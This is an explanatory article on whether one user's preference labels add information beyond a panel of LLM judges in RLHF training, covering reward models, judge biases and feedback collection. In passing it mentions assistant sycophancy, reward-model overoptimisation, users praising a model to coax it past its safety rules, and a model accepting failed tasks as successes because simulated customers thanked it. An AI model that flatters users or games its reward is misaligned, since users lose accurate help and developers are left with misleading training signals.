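# Human feedback versus LLM-judge scores as a training signal: what one user's preferences add

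## What the two kinds of label are and what it means to add information

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained in stages. It first learns to predict text, then learns from worked examples to respond to requests, and then learns from comparisons, in which a rater looks at two answers to the same request and records which is better. Each recorded verdict is a *label*. Developers paid people to rate answers for the first widely used assistants, but have since handed much of the work to other language models, which do it for a small fraction of the price. An *LLM judge* is a large language model asked to score an answer or pick the better of two. A *judge panel* is a group of LLM judges whose verdicts are combined into one score.

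Labels could also come from a *daily user*, someone who uses the assistant every day for their own work and life. A daily user can label far fewer answers than a panel can, and labelling takes up their time, so it makes sense only if their labels contain information that the panel's scores lack.

### How a verdict becomes training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method in its title into three steps. First, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect preference labels and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answer a rater will prefer. Third, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

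The link between labels and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and the formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that answer A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

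Developers train the reward model on many labelled pairs and penalise it by −log P for each pair, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen answer 1 point below. Training reduces the average penalty over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers.

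The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates the rater's judgement, so hard enough optimisation will find high-scoring answers that read badly.

This procedure uses the same formula whether a label comes from a contractor, a language model or a daily user, which is why developers could swap one source for another so easily.

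In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic using both human and AI labels. People labelled which answers were more helpful, and a language model, working from about ten written principles, labelled which were less harmful. They called the technique reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested language models as graders and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Lambert now counts AI feedback as a default method, though he says it has not fully replaced human labels and that companies often treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

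### Which human?

"Human feedback" can come from three different kinds of rater, and most of the published evidence concerns the hired annotator. For InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later assistants, OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and had them rank four to nine answers per request. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted, and they skipped requests where they could not tell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, acknowledges that a labeler's reading of a request may differ from what its writer intended. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

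Pooling many people's labels produces a crowd average. If 70 out of 100 people prefer answer A, the reward model fits their labels best when A leads by about 0.85, because the formula converts that lead to 70%. The preferences of the other 30 people appear only as uncertainty in the score. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that standard preference modelling averages over everyone who gave feedback. It also divides this uncertainty into uncertainty about which person is answering and variation in one person's answers from occasion to occasion. When all the labels come from a single user, only the variation in that person's answers remains.

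Averaging can hide individual preferences even when people judge answers to their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website from which Zheng and colleagues gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Each voter knows what they wanted, but the votes are pooled to compare models across all visitors, so the result doesn't show what any one person preferred.

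LLM judges' preferences are probably closest to the crowd average. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the judges agree with people because many of these models were trained on human preferences. Their 80% figure measures agreement with expert and crowd votes, so it doesn't show how often a judge would agree with one particular person about that person's own errands.

The daily user has two pieces of knowledge that neither an annotator nor a judge can get from the text: what the request was for, and what happened afterwards. Take an invented case. A tenant asks for a message to the landlord about a broken boiler. One answer sets out the dates, the relevant clause of the lease and a deadline. The other is three friendly lines. An annotator would have good reasons to choose the thorough one. The tenant knows that this landlord reads messages on a phone and responds well to a polite nudge, and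 a day later the tenant also knows whether the boiler works. (A label given the moment the answers appear can reflect the purpose but not the outcome. For the outcome to count, the user has to label late, or go back and relabel.)

Choosing whom to ask for feedback is an old problem. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective matters. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a request should also label the answers. The reason for separating the two roles is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or beneficial.

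### Three questions under one title

Asking what one user's preferences add runs together three questions:

1. *Prediction.* Do the user's past labels help to predict that user's later labels, beyond what the panel's score already predicts?
2. *Benefit.* Do the labels track what is good for the user?
3. *Training.* Does training on the labels produce a better assistant for that user?

A user's labels can be highly predictable without showing what helps the user. If someone always prefers the answer that praises their draft, an assistant that learns from their labels may do them no good. Lambert cites a version of this worry from development economics, that a record of what people chose describes their behaviour but doesn't establish what ought to be done. Labels might also be right about what helped on each occasion but depend on circumstances that never recur, such as a particular landlord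 and boiler, in which case past labels would not help predict the next one.

There is experimental evidence for the split between prediction and training, though it comes from paid annotators and crowdworkers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, then tested both against human choices that neither had seen. The model trained on human labels matched those choices more often on all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmless dialogue. They then trained an assistant with each reward model and asked human evaluators to compare the results. The evaluators had no significant preference on summaries or helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of answers harmless from the assistant trained with AI feedback, against 76%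 from the one trained with human feedback.

In a smaller comparison in the same work, Lee and colleagues used two different prompts to produce AI labels for summaries. The reward model that predicted human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%) led to the worse assistant, with evaluators preferring the other assistant's summaries 59% of the time. This is one pair of assistants on one task, so it shouldn't carry much weight alone. Still, a finding that a user's labels improve prediction does not establish that they improve the assistant.

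The training question also requires a way to measure how well answers fit the individual user, and the obvious choice, an LLM judge's score, is suspect. In *APM* (2026), LLM judges scored answers for this fit, and a larger model got scores 16 to 30 percent higher than a much smaller one, although neither had any information about any user. The scores therefore reflected general quality rather than personal fit. Using human raters only partly solves the problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators compared generic answers with personalised ones and found only marginal benefits, and for some open-source models a loss of quality. But those annotators were standing in for the users, so they faced the same problem as hired annotators, who have to guess what somebody else wanted.

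### The case for each starting view

LLM judges are much cheaper than human annotators. Lambert puts a human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label at under one cent. At that price, five judges can each label 400 pairs for less than $20. The low price also makes much larger datasets practical. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had human annotators verify a small core of pairs, used those to guide LLM judges, and ended up with 26 million curated pairs for training reward models. A daily user's output is small by comparison. Even for the single task of summarisation, 400 labels is less than half of one percent of the 92,000 human comparisons in the data that Lee and colleagues used.

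Judges are also more consistent than a user, who may label in a hurry, and they can grade kinds of request that the user has never made. There is some evidence that the two sources overlap. When Lee and colleagues trained on human and AI labels together, the assistant beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone, a difference within the noise. Those human labels came from annotators, so we can't assume the result carries over to a single user, but if it does, a developer could skip the personal labels and lose nothing.

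A user's label can add information even if the user isn't a careful labeller, because the user may know facts that aren't in the text the judge is given. The judge's verdict depends on that text, so if two people send the same request and need opposite things, the judge gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. A better judge has the same problem, and so do five judges, because their errors are correlated when they all lack the same fact. That fact has to come from someone who knows it, such as the user.

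In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at 5,000 people in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. About 50% leaned towards full, expansive answers and 36% towards concise ones. They were far less divided on tone, with 84.5% leaning serious and 4.9% casual. These figures are rough because a language model inferred the preferences from chat histories. If they are taken at face value, a judge that always favoured the fuller answer would match about 58% of the people who lean either way, on pairs that differ only in length. On pairs that differ only in tone, a judge that always favoured the serious answer would match about 95%. How much personal labels can add therefore probably varies a great deal with the quality being judged.

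Both cases fit Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the bias. That favours the user's labels if there are enough of them, and 400 may or may not be enough.

### An invented user with 400 pairs

The following example and its numbers are invented. One user labels 400 pairs of answers from daily use, choosing the better answer in each pair. Five LLM judges label the same 400 pairs. Each judge has to choose, so there is always a majority. The panel majority agrees with the user on 280 pairs (70%). The *gap* is the other 120 pairs (30%), on which the user and the panel majority prefer different answers.

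Agreement of 70% is unremarkable. Random guessing would give 50%, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Lee and colleagues' AI labels matched human labels roughly 67% to 78% of the time, depending on task and prompt. A developer who saw only the 70% figure would conclude that the panel works about as well as other panels.

*Added information* is the improvement in predicting a user's new labels when that user's past labels are used along with the panel score, compared with using the panel score alone. The labels being predicted must be new because a program that memorised the 400 labels could reproduce all of them and still might predict the next one no better than the panel score does.

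The counts of 280 agreements and 120 disagreements don't determine how much information the user's labels add. If all 120 disagreements are slips with no pattern, past labels don't help predict where the user will differ from the panel, so they add no information. If all 120 come from one steady habit, such as preferring the shorter answer whenever the text is a message to send, past labels would reveal the habit, and accuracy on new pairs could rise from 70% to nearly 100%. A mix of slips and habits would fall somewhere in between.

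## Building the panel of AI judges and finding out what it measures

How much a user's labels appear to add depends on how good the panel is. If the judges favour whichever answer they read first, the user's labels will correct that bias and look informative, even though a better judging procedure could have removed it with little effort. A developer should therefore make the panel as good as is reasonable before comparing its scores with anyone's labels. Researchers have tested most of the design choices, but nearly always against labels from annotators, website visitors or other language models rather than from people grading their own assistant.

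### Scores or pairwise verdicts

A judge can grade each answer separately, say from 1 to 10, or read two answers and pick the better one. Grades are convenient because reinforcement learning needs a number for every new answer, and because grading ten answers takes only ten judgments, while comparing every pair takes 45.

Grades bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges grade pairs of answers to 5,000 requests. GPT-4 had already picked a winner in each pair. On a ten-point scale, two of the larger judges gave even the losing answers an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the winner higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two answers in another 42.5%. With the ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1% of pairs. Grades also varied from run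 to run. Over ten runs on the same answer, even the steadiest judges gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time.

Developers can partly remedy this by averaging the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the language model assigns to it before writing a grade. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 20% chance of a 7, 50% of an 8 and 30% of a 9, and gives another answer 40%, 50% and 10% for the same grades. The most likely grade is 8 for both, but the weighted grades are 8.1 and 7.7, which breaks the tie. Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted grades usually matched or beat written ones, by up to 5 percentage points of average accuracy. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

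A judge's overall correlation with reference labels can also overstate how well it chooses between answers to the same request. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 requests with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between requests, which don't help in choosing an answer. When the judge chose one of the four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

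The user in the invented example compares two answers to the same request, so it makes sense for the judges to give pairwise verdicts too. Training can still use these verdicts, either as the share of judges who chose each answer or through a reward model fitted to them.

### A rubric or an overall impression

A rubric lists what the judge should look for, such as accuracy and completeness. It makes a verdict easier to inspect but introduces its own biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared the rankings that judges produced with a fixed rubric order and with an order balanced across arrangements. It reports that the top-ranked answer changed in 21–38% of cases, even for the least biased judge. Shuffling the rubric is therefore a minimum precaution.

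A rubric also leaves open how much each criterion counts. The invented user gives one overall verdict per pair, so the closest counterpart is a plain question about which answer serves the request better. (A rubric describing this user's own tastes would make a profile-conditioned judge, meaning a judge that receives information about the user before grading. That is a separate comparison.)

### Swapping the order and asking again

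Which answer comes first can change a pairwise judge's verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders and forcing a choice. The judges reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs by picking the same position both times. Among three small judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the inconsistency rate ranged from 25.3% to 76.2%.

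A judge whose verdict depends on the order of the responses 24% of the time would do this on 96 of the invented user's 400 pairs. The user and the panel disagree on only 120 pairs, so a developer who shows the judges each pair in only one order could mistake a good deal of position bias for the user's personal taste.

The direction of the bias depends on the judge and the material. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the order of the answers affected Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5's response, and in 794 of them the model favoured whichever answer came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. On general chat questions, however, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same Haiku model within about 4 percentage points of an even split between positions. A published bias figure is therefore a poor substitute for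 testing the judge on the user's own requests.

The usual fix is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and combine the results. If the provider supplies probabilities, the developer can average the judge's probability of choosing answer A across the two orders and take the more likely answer. Otherwise, if the two results disagree, a third request in random order can break the tie. Asking in both orders doubles the panel's cost, but the total for the 400 invented pairs stays under $40.

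Asking a judge the same question again in the same order measures how steady the judge is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the flip rate as the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict, so a judge that chooses A in seven runs out of ten has a flip rate of 0.3. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges with fixed settings differed about 40-fold in stability, and verdicts flipped most on near-ties.

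A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves but favoured one position by more than 10 percentage points. Repeating the question on about 50 pairs is enough to learn how noisy each judge is, and repeating it on all 400 adds little because the runs tend to make the same errors.

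### Votes, weights and developers

The simplest way to combine five verdicts is a majority vote. Giving stronger judges more weight has helped little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weighted nine judges by their measured accuracy and raised the panel from 72.0% correct to 72.2%. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) found no benefit from weighting by the models' stated confidence, because it did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

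Equal weights also keep the user's labels out of the panel score. If the developer instead weights each judge by how often it agrees with this user, the score already reflects those labels, so a later test will underestimate what they add.

Using models from different developers makes the judges' opinions only slightly more independent. In Kohli's data, the errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Mixing developers is still sensible because it costs nothing extra and makes the panel less dependent on one model's peculiarities.

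### Why five judges are worth about two

The case for using a panel depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If five such judges each agreed with the user on 70% of pairs, the majority would agree with the user on 84%, and all five would be wrong together on about one pair in 400. Voting helps much less when the judges share mistakes.

The loss has a simple formula. Record each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of that record. If k judges have the same v and the average correlation between two judges' errors is rho, then the share of judges who are wrong has variance

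v × (1 + (k − 1)rho) / k

For n independent judges the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the actual panel:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)rho)

For a panel of five judges, the effective number of independent judges (n_eff) falls from five to one as the correlation between them (rho) rises from 0 to 1. Adding more judges can't raise n_eff above 1/rho.

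Kohli applied this to nine models from seven developers. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

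All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the thousand items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Shared difficulty of the items explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the panel slightly worse, leaving it equivalent to 1.94 independent votes.

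Classifying sentences is quite different from comparing an assistant's answers, and when people disagree, the minority verdict isn't clearly an error. But Kohli also ran the nine judges on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and got an n_eff of 1.99 votes. The panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs, so a panel with a low n_eff can still be accurate, though most of its judges could be removed without much loss.

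The invented panel has an assumed error correlation of 0.39, so its five judges are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.39), or about 1.95 independent votes. Doubling the panel to ten would raise that to 2.22, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 2.56.

Repeated runs of a single model do worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between runs of the same Qwen3 judge and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula, five runs with an error correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes.

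On three of Kohli's four datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But a developer needs known answers to find out which judge is best, and the best judge on one dataset may not be the best on another. A panel mostly protects against choosing a bad judge, and three to five judges provide nearly all of that protection.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A unanimous panel can still be wrong. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, a wrong unanimous verdict would have been extremely rare.

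Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied the same problem in models that answer questions rather than grade answers. Fifty-three graduate students collected 265,000 responses to hard science and mathematics problems, asking each question 50 times per model. A model's agreement with itself predicted correctness, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement with itself on 77% of the science results, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate.

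Ding also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that, among the smaller ones, the two companies' models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. The models are older and the questions were chosen for difficulty, so we shouldn't assume the 48% holds for everyday requests. But the same cause of error applies to those requests: models with similar training can share a misconception, and counting votes won't reveal it.

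On some of the 120 pairs where the invented user and the panel differ, all five judges will disagree with the user. The user may have made a mistake or may have relied on a fact that none of the five judges had, and we can't tell which from the size of the majority.

### What the score stands for

Adding judges to a panel makes its score a more precise measure of whatever the judges have in common, which may not be what people care about. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which studied judges of text in Indian languages, found that larger panels converged on the judges' shared standard, even where that standard missed something people valued.

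Liu and colleagues, who trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, combined all the language models from their labelling system into one judge ensemble and compared it with their best reward model, which has only 8 billion parameters but learned from human-guided data. The figures are percentages.

| Test | What it mainly checks | Judge ensemble | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Correctness on hard problems | 87.8 | 83.4 |
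| PPE Correctness | Answers with a verifiable solution | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mixed skills, harder items | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 93.9 | 97.8 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by Chatbot Arena visitors | 75.7 | 79.8 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 82.6 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | Substance despite differences in style | 89.0 | 96.0 |

The ensemble did better on the two tests of correctness and worse on the other five. A separate check in the same work showed a similar pattern when language models relabelled pairs that people had already verified. The models matched the human label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without AI tools.

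So human guidance supplied something the judges lacked, particularly where taste was involved. But the human labels came from fewer than 20 trained annotators, who followed written guidelines that limited how much their own preferences could count. The result therefore doesn't show how much a single person's labels would add.

A developer might try to get round this by telling the judges what to value. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) took 10,794 votes on subjective requests from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. For each pair of answers, they had GPT-4o write one set of criteria favouring the answer the voter chose and another favouring the rejected one. They then asked each judge to apply the criteria it was shown.

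On requests about topics held out for testing, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the criteria 95.7% of the time when they favoured the visitor's choice and 89.3% when they favoured the other answer. The figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were 95.1% and 83.3%, so its error rate more than tripled when the criteria went against the visitor's choice. Jia and colleagues conclude that the judges have learned the crowd's preferences and tend to revert to them.

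A 4-billion-parameter model that Jia and colleagues trained for the task scored 97.0% and 97.5%, so GPT-4o's criteria contained enough information to get the answer right, even the criteria it wrote for the losing answers. The bias is modest, since GPT-4.1 still followed an unpopular criterion about nine times out of ten. The bigger obstacle for an ordinary panel is that it isn't given the criterion. Without criteria, the best of seven reward models (an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model) averaged 68.7% on these same subjective votes.

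Judges differ among themselves, so "the crowd's preference" is still too simple a description. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected overall verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of answers, along with comparisons on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. The aim was to find out whether judges disagree because they assess the attributes differently or because they give the same attributes different weight.

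The judges disagreed mostly about how much weight to give each attribute. Pairs of judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, excluding two models with severe position bias. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, even though all 19 found plan B more specific and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found plan A more insightful.

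Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted in each judge's overall choices. Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed from other judges' weights, with an average correlation of 0.61 between judges. One of Google's Gemma models weighted following instructions above correctness, and an older one weighted empathy above correctness.

The judges' shared perception was weaker on correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Some disagreements between judges therefore come from factual errors, and a developer shouldn't treat them all as differences in taste.

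Keeping each judge's attribute comparisons but learning new weights for them from reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. The labels came from public datasets, not individual users, but the result suggests that a judge may assess what a person cares about and give it too little weight, which would be easier to correct than not assessing it at all.

The panel's score, then, can fairly be read as an estimate of which answer would please most people. It is skewed toward the priorities of the particular judges and is more reliable on correctness than on taste. Replacing one judge can change the score even if the new judge is just as accurate.

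### Checks to run first

The developer should fix the model versions, prompt and voting rule before looking at any of the user's labels. Saving the judges' raw replies also helps. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, but their program recorded any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and didn't keep the text, so they could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from the debate.

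To measure *order-swap consistency*, the developer shows the judges every pair in both orders and counts how often each judge's verdict changes. The panel's majority verdict needs the same test, because the judges' position biases may partly cancel out if they are opposite but won't if they are the same. Some changes are to be expected. Yang and colleagues found that even one of their stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a deliberately tricky set of pairs. If the majority verdict changes with the order, the panel has no settled verdict on that pair, and the developer should mark the pair before counting it as a disagreement with the user.

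Published results on judges' sensitivity to length depend on the method. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict for 21 judges and found correlations of at most about 0.01. Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to answers and found that it swayed their smallest judge 54.7% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13% of the time. A developer can run both tests by recording how often each judge picks the longer answer, then padding some losing answers to see whether they start to win. The padding test is more informative because a longer answer may deserve to win, but filler doesn't make an answer better.

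*Accuracy on items with known answers.* Agreement with human preferences hardly separates good judges from poor ones. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and all of them agreed with human experts 79% to 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, their accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B scored close to the best judges on MT-Bench (84.1%) but got only 66.4% on JudgeBench.

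A public benchmark won't cover the user's own kinds of request, so it helps to make some test pairs from the user's requests. Each pair contains a sound answer and a copy that changes a date or drops a condition the user asked for, and the judges should choose the original. Fifty pairs are enough to identify a weak judge but not to rank good ones, because a judge that gets 45 right could have a true accuracy from about 79% to 96%.

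## Collecting the user's labels and measuring how noisy they are

The user's labels need checking as much as the judges' verdicts do, because people often contradict themselves. Someone who prefers answer A today might pick B tomorrow. When a slip like that disagrees with the panel, it looks the same as a real difference in taste. So the developer needs to ask for preferences in a way that keeps slips rare, and then measure how many remain.

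### Five ways to give feedback

Users express opinions about an assistant's answers in several ways, some of them without meaning to.

| Form | Effort | Main bias | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind choice between two answers | Reading both answers | Haste, and favouring one position | Which answer the user prefers |
| Thumb up or down | One click | Users click mostly when annoyed or delighted | Whether one answer pleased the user |
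| Written reason or correction | A sentence or more | Users mention only faults they can name | What was wrong, and often how to fix it |
| Edit | Minutes, though the user may need to do it anyway | Users edit only answers worth repairing | The exact words the user wanted to change |
| Behaviour, such as rephrasing, copying or abandoning | None | The same act can have opposite causes | A hint that something went well or badly |

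The blind choice matches the panel's pairwise verdicts, but at a minute per pair, the invented user would need almost seven hours to label all 400 pairs.

Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes almost no effort, but users rarely do it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for their own work. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. That is about one rating for every two developers, and at that rate one user would need more than a century to produce 400 labels.

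Even when people click, it may be unclear what they are rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback tool. They then had 24 eBay employees assess the tools in a dozen products, and watched 13 eBay customers try a prototype. The existing tools almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Customers disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. Some of those who had to report a serious problem skipped the thumbs at first because they thought the buttons were only for a simple vote.

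Frik and colleagues still recommend thumbs, since customers found a five-star scale vague and too fine-grained. They would add six to eight preset reasons and a text box, all optional, and give people a few seconds to withdraw their feedback. One customer pointed out that people send things "in the heat of the moment". The study was about ease of use, and nobody checked whether the feedback was accurate. The customers worked through imagined problems, and only one of them used eBay's AI features daily. But the confusion over what a thumb refers to is easy to avoid with only one user, who can be asked the same plain question as the judges.

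A written reason can show whether a user is pointing out a general fault or expressing a personal preference. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections from real chat logs and had a language model decide which should apply to anyone who asked the same question. It judged that about 48% should. It classed the rest as personal, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

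The researchers then tested the complaints that should apply to everyone. A language model revising the faulty answers fixed 89% of the problems when it had the user's comment and 70% when it didn't. A smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. An LLM judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the comment had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because another language model decided what counted as fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On errors that the researchers had planted, agreement with the human check was strong (0.81), and the judge chose the repaired answer more often, 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. Even so, a judge sometimes fails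 to reward a revision for fixing a fault that a user pointed out.

When a user edits an answer, the developer gets a pair made up of the assistant's version and the user's. The subtitle of *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) calls this a medley of preference, supervision and reward. The user preferred the new version, the new version is an example to imitate, and the amount of editing indicates how far off the first attempt was. Some evidence suggests that such narrow corrections make good training data. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned more from pairs that differed in one repaired passage than from ordinary rankings of two answers. However, users don't bother to edit a hopeless answer, so edits don't capture the worst failures.

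Behaviour takes the least effort to collect but is the hardest source to interpret. A user may copy an answer to use it or to rewrite it, and may abandon a conversation because the problem is solved or because the assistant is useless. Replies are somewhat clearer. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate the sentiment of each message that followed an answer, and found some sentiment in about 8% of all turns (7% negative and 1% positive). The model's ratings matched those of two human readers on 75% of a sample.

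Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, classified every message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. Complaints, corrections and rephrased requests were common in later turns, and praise was rare. In one collection, much of the praise came from people trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, who encouraged it whenever it complied. When GPT-4o-mini classified messages automatically as positive, negative or no feedback, it was right only 55% of the time. A developer who wants labels good enough to compare with the panel's verdicts will have to ask the user for them.

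### Which answers get a label

*Selection bias* arises when the chance that someone rates an answer depends on how good the answer was. Suppose a user is happy with 800 of 1,000 answers, and rates 2% of those and 20% of the other 200. The user will have given 16 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29%, despite being happy with 80% of the answers.

The gap between raw ratings and actual answer quality may be just as large in real systems. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a commercial system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, against 83% after correction. In their own test with simulated feedback, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. They reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points by grouping requests by topic, weighting each topic by how common it was, and supplying rough estimates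 of how often people click each thumb. Without those estimates, the error was still 22 to 33 points. So collecting more ratings won't correct the bias unless the developer also knows when people tend to click.

Which answers the user chooses to label could bias the measured agreement with the panel in either direction. Agreement will look too high if the user labels only glaring failures, because the judges will probably notice those too. It will look too low if the user labels mainly answers that missed something only the user knew.

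With a single cooperative user, random sampling is a simpler remedy than statistical correction. The software picks requests at random, say one in five, shows the user two answers to each and asks for a choice. It should also record the pairs the user skips, because skipping dull or difficult choices would bring the bias back.

### What to hide, and when to ask

The user shouldn't know which model wrote which answer or which answer the panel chose. The software should randomise the order of the two answers and record it, since people may favour a position, as judges do. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators compared 120 pairs without knowing which models had written them, and saw the answers in an order shuffled for each person.

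That experiment also let raters declare a tie. One annotator who agreed less with the rest was excluded. Among the remaining five, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, and when two annotators both picked a side, they usually picked the same one. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference was big enough to matter. A developer can collect this information without losing verdicts to ties by requiring a choice and then asking whether the preference is strong or slight.

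When to collect a label is a harder decision, because an immediate label can't reflect the outcome. In an extreme example from *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small model learned from the replies of simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had completed their task. Of the attempts it accepted as successes, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

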